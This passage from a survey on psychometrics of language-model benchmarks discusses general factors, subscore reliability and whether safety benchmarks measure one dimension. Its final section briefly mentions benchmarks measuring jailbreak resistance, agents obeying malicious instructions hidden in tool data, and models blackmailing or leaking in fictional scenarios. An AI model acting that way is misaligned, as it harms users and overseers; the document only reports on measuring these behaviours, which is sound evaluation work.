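Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The metrics were scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. When Kearns predicted each task's scores from model size and correlated the residuals, the average fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of a possible 19. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. So size explains part of the positive correlation between tasks, but most of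 it remains among models of similar size.

Kearns went on to build size into the factor model itself. The structured capabilities model keeps the usual factor equation and adds a second one for the factors, f, which represent a model's capabilities:

f = w log(n) + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w contains the effect of size on each capability, and u is the part of each capability that size doesn't predict. Because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, Kearns also transformed each score s using log((s − c)/(1 − s)), where c is the score expected from guessing.

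| Factor model | Scores | Shares of the largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Original | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Plain | Transformed | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Structured (includes size) | Transformed | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

(The shares are of the variance that the factors explain.)

The dominant factor disappears in the middle row, where Kearns has transformed the scores but not yet added size to the model, so the shape of the scores accounts for the change. This contradicts Kearns's conclusion, drawn from comparing the top and bottom rows, that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory.

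There may be a general factor even without a dominant one. The factor model allows its factors to correlate, and the three largest factors in the structured version all rise with size. As the earlier maths and coding example showed, two correlated factors can also be described as one general factor and two smaller ones.

The structured model does better on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. It scores 218,743, against 222,038 for the plain model of the same transformed scores (lower is better). This shows that size helps to predict the scores, but it doesn't show that the general factor is only size. In the plain model of the original scores, size accounted for 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. Kearns puts the figure at 25% for the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. In both cases, size leaves more than half of the factor's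 variance unexplained.

Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn. He estimated models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the missing task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, on sequences of events in time. The larger error for size alone is more relevant here, because it shows that a model's scores on other tasks contain a good deal of useful information that its size does not.

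Adjusting for model size also cannot settle how to interpret the general factor. The adjustment is right if size improves many skills separately. But if larger models do better because they have more of one common ability, it removes part of the ability the analyst wanted to measure. Similarly, adjusting children's arithmetic marks for years of schooling would lower the correlations between addition and multiplication tests, but it wouldn't show that there is no general arithmetic ability.

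### Giving every model the same preparation

Differences between models can also hide a general factor. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*, argue that some models do well on a benchmark because their training included similar tasks. They correct for this by training every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them.

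Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then tested them on questions held back from training. The average agreement between benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that a typical pair of benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

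| | Tested as released | Tested after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Training could have created the agreement, for example by making all the models respond in the same way. Zhang and colleagues checked this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For base models, perplexity before the extra training predicted the rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78, so the training seems to have revealed an order that already existed. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, but they expected a lower value because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting general text.

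These results suggest that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but they don't show that the remaining agreement comes from one ability. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model's score on the first component rises with the computing power used to train it. Larger models may learn any task better from the same examples. Of the 61 models, 24 are instruction-tuned versions of base models in the sample, and such pairs become more alike when given the same training.

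The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most of the rest are multiple choice. The method measures what a model could do after adaptation, so the lower agreement in the first column is still the relevant figure for someone who plans to use a model without adapting it.

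The result of training also depends on the data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. A ranking of models after training may therefore partly reflect how well each model suits the training set.

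Wang and Heckel avoid choosing a training set by using reinforcement learning. They first train a model on one question with a known answer. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it whenever it gives the answer it produces most often. This also made the rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, more consistent.

They used the method to compare a base model of 7 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores put the fine-tuned versions about 27 points ahead on average, but the gap almost vanished after the extra training. Size can't explain the original gap, because the models are all the same size, though some of it may come from differences in how each research group ran its tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the answers of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead,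 so equal preparation doesn't remove every difference.

### Rival causes of a general factor

Suppose a general factor remains after an analyst has allowed for date, size, duplicates and preparation. It could still have several causes.

The simplest is one ability that every task uses, as Spearman's theory supposed. The overlapping causes that Godfrey Thomson described in 1916 could produce the same correlations. Imagine a very large number of small, independent abilities. One test draws on a random fraction p₁ of them and another on a random fraction p₂. The correlation between the tests comes from the abilities they happen to share, and on average it is:

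r₁₂ = √p₁ × √p₂

This correlation is the product of √p₁ and √p₂, which is what a single factor with those loadings would produce. Factor analysis therefore returns one factor even if no ability is common to all the tests. If every benchmark used 73% of the small abilities, the average correlation would be 0.73, the same as Ilić and Gignac found. That much overlap is plausible for language models, since almost any benchmark requires a model to read the question, recall words and facts, and answer in the right form.

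The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Abilities may start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others to grow. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own starting value (a₁ or a₂) plus a fraction c of the other ability:

x₁ = a₁ + cx₂ and x₂ = a₂ + cx₁

If the starting values are uncorrelated and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). When c = 0.5, the correlation is 0.8. In a language model, practice at coding might improve logical reasoning, and better reasoning would in turn improve coding.

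Krakauer distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of tests, from general intelligence as a real capacity that causes the tests to correlate. Thomson and van der Maas accept the statistical regularity but deny that such a capacity causes it.

A general factor among models could come from developers' choices about what to improve, a cause with no close counterpart in human testing. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

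AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, as expected in the contingent world. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, yet they still beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The difference matters for forecasts. In the deep world, progress on any task brings progress on the rest, whereas in the contingent world developers must pay for each gain separately, so broad improvement will last only as long as they can afford the data and computing power.

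### Data that would separate the causes

Scores from finished models can't distinguish these explanations. Controlling for release date doesn't rule out the possibility that skills are correlated only because developers improve them together, since a developer with more money than its rivals could improve every skill more than they do in the same month. The explanations predict different results when someone trains a model on one skill or tests it on something unfamiliar.

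| Cause of the correlations | Training on one skill alone | A task that no developer prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| One common ability | If that ability rises, all tasks improve | Models keep their usual order |
| Overlapping small abilities | Tasks that share the trained abilities improve | Order holds as far as the task uses familiar abilities |
| Mutual reinforcement | Other skills improve gradually as training continues | Order holds if established skills support the new one |
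| Developers improving everything | Only the trained skill improves | The usual order is a poor guide |

The first experiment would train copies of one base model, each on a different skill, so that size, date and previous training are the same. Researchers would test every copy on every skill at several points during training. If the general factor comes from overlap between tasks, improvements should spread according to what the tasks have in common, however long the training lasts, whereas if it comes from skills reinforcing each other, the correlations between skills should grow with time.

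Existing evidence counts against the simplest version of the deep world, in which developers can only raise or lower one ability and scores therefore move together. Hardy and colleagues found that instruction tuning was associated with better instruction following and possibly with worse reasoning on MuSR, although the association with worse reasoning was unstable. Epoch regards the second component in its own data, which it associates with Claude, as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but developers might buy that data even if its benefits spread widely.

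For the second experiment, Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that is absent from the training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

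The picture puzzles of Haznitrama and colleagues come closest to such a test, and scores on them have a near-zero correlation with standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the contingent world. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The puzzles also require a model to interpret images, so a low score could mean poor vision instead of poor reasoning. A better test would include many more models of similar size and date and present the same unfamiliar problems in both words and pictures.

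## Whether the smaller components can be measured reliably

Even if the smaller components are real, and coding skill varies separately from general ability, a separate coding score may not be worth publishing. A score for one part of a test, called a subscore, uses fewer questions than the total, so it contains more random error. With enough error, the total can predict a model's coding skill better than the coding score does.

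Benchmark makers routinely publish subscores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recorded them in 363 of 454 cases. As with subscores, it is uncertain whether components found by factor analysis can be measured reliably. Epoch AI's second component barely passed its comparison with random data.

### Reliability

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, define reliability as the correlation between scores on a test and scores on a parallel test, which has different questions of the same kind. It is also the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the units:

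reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A unit's true score is the average it would get over many parallel tests. If the errors on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 3 points and the true scores across a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15, the reliability is 225/(225 + 9) = 0.96. Among the leading models, the true scores may have a standard deviation of only 3, which gives a reliability of 9/(9 + 9) = 0.50. High reliability across the whole leaderboard therefore doesn't mean that the benchmark reliably measures differences among the leading models.

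Repeating the same questions can't show how much a score depends on which questions the test contains, so it doesn't replace a parallel test. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' scores on a questionnaire about themselves correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. The paper notes that this shows how consistently those 25 models respond, not whether the same factors would appear in other models.

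Longer tests are more reliable. If a test becomes k times as long with questions of the same quality, a reliability of r rises to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Sinharay and colleagues split up a test for prospective primary teachers and found a correlation of 0.42 between two sets of ten science questions. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.68 for the full 30-question science section, close to the 0.72 they give.

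A profile of strengths and weaknesses is harder to measure reliably than the scores it compares. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80, the reliability of their difference is only (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50, because subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common but keeps the errors of both. Smaller principal components are often differences between scores, such as maths minus coding, so they are harder to measure when a strong general factor makes the scores highly correlated.

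### Haberman's criterion

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes guidelines for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. An observed subscore adds value only if it estimates the unit's true subscore more accurately than the unit's total score does.

The measure of accuracy is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It is the fraction by which the average squared error falls, compared with guessing the group's average for everyone. For an estimate from the subscore, the PRMSE equals the subscore's reliability. For an estimate from the total, it is:

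(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

Take a subscore with a reliability of 0.70 and a total with a reliability of 0.95:

| Correlation between true subscore and true total | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.857 | Total |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60² × 0.95 = 0.342 | Subscore |

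The two estimates are equally accurate when the correlation is √(0.70/0.95) = 0.86. At higher correlations, the part of the test may still measure something slightly different from the whole, but the subscore's errors are larger than that difference.

The teachers' test had 30 questions in each of four subjects. The maths subscore had a reliability of 0.85, higher than the total score's PRMSE of 0.76 for maths, so the subscore was the better estimate of the true maths score. The other three subscores had reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.72, and the total score was the better estimate of the true score in each of those subjects.

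Publishers can also combine the two estimates. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a candidate who scored 12 out of 30 in maths, where the average was 19.4, but whose total was close to average. The estimate of her true maths score is 13.1 from the subscore, 18.3 from the total, and 14.4 from a weighted average of both. On this test, the weighted average was more accurate than either estimate alone in all four subjects, with a PRMSE between 0.79 and 0.87. However, it is harder to explain to readers. On an AI leaderboard, for example, a model's coding score would rise partly because it did well at maths.

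### How often subscores pass

In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied the criterion to 25 tests in use. Sinharay and colleagues report that 16 of the tests had no subscore that passed, although subscores were published for several of them anyway. In the other nine, only some subscores passed, and each of those tests averaged at least 24 questions per subscore.

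Sinharay's simulations suggested that a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 to add value beyond the total score. That correlation is corrected for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Length alone isn't enough. In a school reading test with 55 vocabulary questions and 18 comprehension questions, the two parts correlated at 0.65, or 0.92 after correction. The total score predicted true vocabulary scores slightly better than the vocabulary subscore did, with a PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean squared error) of 0.87 compared with the subscore's reliability of 0.85. For comprehension, the total's PRMSE was 0.78 and the subscore's reliability was 0.59.

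Subscores based on only a few questions can easily mislead. On a version of the teachers' test with ten questions per subject, 384 candidates scored 8 in maths and 4 in science. On each of two parallel versions, only 68% of them did better in maths than in science. Of 373 candidates who had first looked stronger in science, only about half did better in science again, partly because the maths questions were easier.

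A subscore can fail the criterion even when there are two factors. *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning* analysed a questionnaire completed by 827 people. A model with separate factors for satisfaction and self-confidence fitted better than the alternative, but the total score predicted each factor more accurately than that factor's own subscore did (0.80 against 0.71 for satisfaction, and 0.90 against 0.71 for self-confidence). A researcher could reasonably keep both factors in a theory and still report only the total score.

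The survey may understate how often subscores add value for some AI benchmarks, because nearly all the tests in it marked answers only as right or wrong. *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items* (Gorney and Sinharay, 2024) found that subscores add value more often when questions have more than two possible scores, as with partial credit.

### Factors in small samples

Haberman's criterion takes the grouping of questions as given. If the grouping comes from a factor analysis, it may be due to chance. The risk depends on the number of units, the number of metrics that load on each factor, and the size of the loadings.

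The standard error of a correlation is about (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), where n is the number of units. For a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.14 with 29 models, 0.10 with 60 and 0.02 with 1,000. If two metrics each have a loading of 0.3 on a group factor, the factor raises their correlation by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is less than one standard error with 60 models. Loadings of 0.7 would raise it by 0.49, which should be detectable even in a small sample.

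No fixed minimum sample size is enough for every factor. Haznitrama and colleagues treat more than 100 units as a requirement for factor analysis, and their 156 models meet it, but some factors may need more.

More metrics per factor make the factor easier to measure. If the metrics have nothing else in common, the reliability of their average as a measure of the factor is:

| Metrics on the factor | Each loading 0.5 | Each loading 0.8 |
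|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

A factor with only two metrics is fragile even when the loadings look high, because the evidence for it is a single correlation. A correlation of 0.5 could come from two loadings of 0.71, or from loadings of 0.9 and 0.56. A third metric makes it possible to calculate all three loadings, and a fourth makes it possible to test whether a single factor fits the data. Metrics on other factors can also help determine the loadings, but only if the factors correlate. Removing either of the two metrics eliminates the factor. The two metrics may also have only a question format in common, or only very low counts, as could be true of the component made up of Twitter and Delicious.

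In the 60-model study by Maimon and colleagues, the four tasks listed for social and ethical judgement have weak loadings, between 0.33 and 0.38 in absolute value, and two are negative. If those tasks had nothing else in common, an equally weighted combination would measure the factor with a reliability of about 0.36. Using all 44 tasks should increase the reliability. Maimon and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for tasks grouped by factor. But alpha is calculated from the correlations among the tasks, so it reflects everything they share, including any general ability, and doesn't show how well the tasks measure the specific factor.

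Researchers often check stability with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares a factor's loadings in two analyses:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are a metric's loadings in the first and second analysis, and φ = 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. φ can be high even when the factors are very different. If four metrics load at 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 in one analysis and at 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 in the other, φ is still 0.80. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, found that random factor solutions could exceed 0.85 on a questionnaire with 17 questions and three factors. A congruence of 0.85 is therefore informative only when compared with the values that random solutions produce.

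### Domain scores on AI benchmarks

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested whether the subject scores on Humanity's Last Exam measure distinct abilities, using the answers of 29 models to 428 text-only questions in eight domains. If the domains are distinct, models' answers to questions in the same domain should be more alike than a single ability predicts.

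The answers showed little sign of separate abilities for different domains. Domain labels accounted for 3.5% of the variance in the three largest components of the answers. In simulated datasets with a single ability, they accounted for 3.1% on average, and for more than 4.2% in only 5% of the datasets. After the general factor was removed, questions in the same domain correlated barely more than questions in different domains.

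The simulations also included models with two or three abilities, correlated to varying degrees. They showed that 29 models were enough to detect clearly distinct abilities, but not abilities that differed only slightly. Model rankings also varied between domains somewhat more than expected from a single ability, so small differences between abilities remain possible.

An earlier version by Sharma and colleagues gave an omega-hierarchical of 0.998 as its main evidence for a single factor. That figure should not count as evidence, because the formula left out the group factors that could have lowered it. For 428 questions that each load at 0.6, the formula gives 0.996 however the questions are grouped.

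The domain scores are also very noisy. The average accuracy on the 18 engineering questions is 13%. A model with that accuracy has a standard error of √(0.13 × 0.87/18), or 8 percentage points, while the domains' average accuracies range only from 13% to 19%. This is a good reason not to read much into a model's engineering score, even if engineering is a separate ability. The questions also measure the strongest models least precisely, and users are most likely to look for differences among those models.

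The results for MMLU, a much longer benchmark, suggest the opposite. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 language models' answers to 14,042 questions and divided the subjects into STEM and the rest. Ability in the two groups correlated at 0.965, yet a statistical model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability.

Under Sinharay's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.965 is far too high for separate scores, but that rule comes from tests short enough for people to sit, and MMLU has 3,153 STEM questions. If the two abilities vary equally and the total weights them by number of questions, the true STEM score and the true total correlate at about 0.98. Even a total with no error would then have a PRMSE of 0.96 for predicting the true STEM score. The standard error of a STEM score is at most 0.9 percentage points, so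 if true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its reliability is 0.99. That is slightly above 0.96, so the STEM score would qualify to be reported separately.

That margin can still affect decisions. According to Paquin and Jain, choosing the top 50 models by the total would miss about 22% of the models that suit STEM work. Some of the missed models are probably near-ties. The 1,000 models also include only 50 combinations of base family and size.

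They also conclude that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts, not reasoning. The evidence is weaker here, because their measures of a question's complexity explain less than 4% of the variation in difficulty, and the split between STEM and other subjects only roughly separates reasoning from recall.

### Requirements for publishing separate scores

Before publishing separate scores, a study should show that the same factors appear in models it didn't use to find them. It should keep each model family on one side of the split, because near-copies on both sides would make replication too easy. Newer models are a harder test, and Maimon and colleagues' factors predicted them much less accurately. Replication is especially important when studies disagree about the number of factors, as they do over whether AI safety benchmarks have two or three.

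Hardy and colleagues expect their most complex model would fit best if they sampled more questions from each benchmark, but they warn that a better fit wouldn't make that model more likely to be the true structure. Their check with randomly assigned questions gives a more useful baseline for judging fit.

The factors should also still appear when a study removes some of the metrics. Removing one at a time is too weak a test if the table contains near-duplicates, because the remaining copy will still produce the factor. A study should therefore also remove whole groups of similar benchmarks, such as all those with the same format or source.

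Finally, each score should improve prediction. Haberman's criterion is a reasonable minimum, but *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that it ignores sampling variability. With 29 models, an estimated reliability of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.85, so narrowly meeting the criterion is weak evidence that a score improves prediction. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether the improvement is statistically significant.

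The criterion also only compares a subscore with the total, so a subscore can meet it and still be too unreliable to use. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.789 for models' scores on a general factor and describes that as too low for high-stakes decisions. At that level, the standard error is √(1 − 0.789) = 0.46 standard deviations.

A stronger test uses an outcome outside the benchmark. *Criterion‐Related Validity* describes a method for checking whether subscores explain more of that outcome than the total score does. In many cases they may not. Robinson (2025), in *Dividing Test Scores into Subcomponents*, concludes that only the overall score on the US military's ASVAB test predicts later performance well, and that the nine subtests do little to distinguish types of skill. A coding subscore could be tested in the same way, by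 checking whether it predicts success on real programming work better than the total does.

If the scores are not reliable enough, a publisher can add questions or, as Sinharay and colleagues suggest, merge related subscores. On Humanity's Last Exam, merging engineering with physics and chemistry would give 66 questions instead of 18 and cut the standard error from 8 percentage points to about 4, but the merged score would be less specific.

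## Whether AI safety benchmarks share one dimension

Safety benchmarks test how a language model behaves, for example whether it refuses to help with a crime or avoids repeating common falsehoods. Leaderboards average the results as they do capability scores, and readers take a higher average to mean a safer model. That is right only if the benchmarks measure something other than general capability and rank models in a similar order on it.

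### Capability in safety scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety scores follow capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score. The scores they list run from −7.56 for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

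They then arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer behaviour, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
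| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that another language model rates more highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Smaller differences in the treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More failed attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Fewer correct answers about hazardous biology | −0.88 |

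(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse. QuALITY is included because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do.)

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so several safety benchmarks correlate with capability as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low and concluded that around half of safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability.

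"Safetywashing" does not class WMDP as open to safetywashing, because more capable models do worse on it. But the sign of a correlation doesn't matter when counting dimensions. WMDP's correlation with capability is −0.88, so the WMDP score is close to a capability score with the sign reversed.

Capability can also make two safety benchmarks correlate, positively or negatively, when they have nothing else in common. If capability were the only link between ETHICS and TruthfulQA, their correlation would be about 0.67, the product of their correlations with capability (0.82 and 0.81). On the same assumption, TruthfulQA and the WMDP biology score would correlate at about −0.71. Neither figure would be evidence that the benchmarks share a safety property or that two safety properties conflict.

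The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, the 95% interval for Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 runs from about −0.06 to 0.64, so its true correlation could be close to MT-Bench's. Noise in a benchmark can also produce a low correlation, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. The high correlations may arise partly because the sample mixes very small and fairly large models.

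The scoring rule can change the result even when the answers stay the same. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One measured calibration error alone. The other, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, and it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is worse because lower scores are better. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while the measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

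### Tests on newer models

Later studies focused more on how models behave as agents, carrying out a task in several steps with tools. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination to use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). However, LMArena ratings are an imperfect measure of capability, which would tend to weaken any link with safety. Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of the ratings correlated at 0.62 with their capability score.

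Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability more directly in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using MMLU and GPQA scores they collected themselves. They correlated each model's average score on the two benchmarks with three kinds of behaviour in about 20 models released in 2024–25, then repeated the analysis for two of those behaviours in about 40 models.

| Behaviour | About 20 models | About 40 models |
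|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Capability predicted success at ordinary tasks much better than it predicted safety. The two safety correlations are too imprecise to show whether more capable models are safer or less safe. For blackmail and leaks, the 95% interval for the change between the samples is −0.25 to 0.78.

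As with calibration, how strongly R-Judge scores correlated with capability depended on the choice of measure. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. Models' average accuracy on the safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but the share of safe records they correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16.

R-Judge's official score, F1, has another problem. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision):

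F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. This gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### Agreement among safety benchmarks

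Safety benchmarks could measure something distinct from capability and still have little in common with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept they are supposed to measure and correlated the model rankings within each group. The rankings agreed consistently across benchmarks for the same capability, but not across benchmarks for the same safety concept. Answers to individual questions showed a broadly similar pattern. Because a concept such as fairness or honesty may have several parts, the paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

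Wang and colleagues compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models. Besides R-Judge, they used InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return, and AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks. Four of the models show how much the results can differ (higher is safer):

| Model | R-Judge (safe records called safe) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
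|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm scores a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may do well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

The median correlation between the benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis kept no factors. But 18 models are too few to detect a moderate common factor, so this isn't strong evidence against one. Correlations from such small samples are also unstable. In an earlier result with seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

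Two tests of models' willingness to help with harmful requests agreed much better. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with StrongREJECT, which tests whether jailbreaks work. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the result is some evidence that this willingness carries over from one test to another, even if safety as a whole does not.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

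The largest factor analysis of this kind comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks and ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every question they kept.

They worked in two stages. For each benchmark, they fitted a separate two-parameter item response model, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then factor-analysed those estimates and let the factors correlate. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They preferred three:

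| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
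| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

Truthfulness was almost independent of refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the factors. Contextual harm correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

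A single factor is clearly not enough, since the one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32, far above the usual limits. Choosing between two and three factors is harder. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, but no solution had a good RMSEA. Parallel analysis supported three factors in its factor-based version and two in its component-based version. The three-factor model's high CFI is also weaker evidence of good fit than it looks, because the model has 21 adjustable parameters to account for only 28 correlations.

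Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four abilities directly to the answers. The two-ability model scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and heavily penalises extra parameters. Predictions for held-out models kept improving up to four abilities, but by less each time. Log-likelihood rose by 14,718 with the second ability, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth. The researchers consider at least two abilities well established and treat the third as a useful description.

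Another reason to doubt the third factor is that the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in an answer. If a model refuses in unusual words, string matching could miss the refusal on both benchmarks, while a language model acting as judge would recognise it. The two sets of scores would then correlate because of how the model phrases its refusals, whatever the requests were about.

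AdvBench makes this explanation more plausible. It forms a separate factor with Health-ORSC, the other string-matched benchmark, with which it correlates at 0.58. One would expect it to join the refusal factor, because it tests refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench does. A factor with only two metrics is fragile in any case. Rescoring the same AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers with a language model would test the explanation. If the factor disappeared, the scoring method would be the likely cause.

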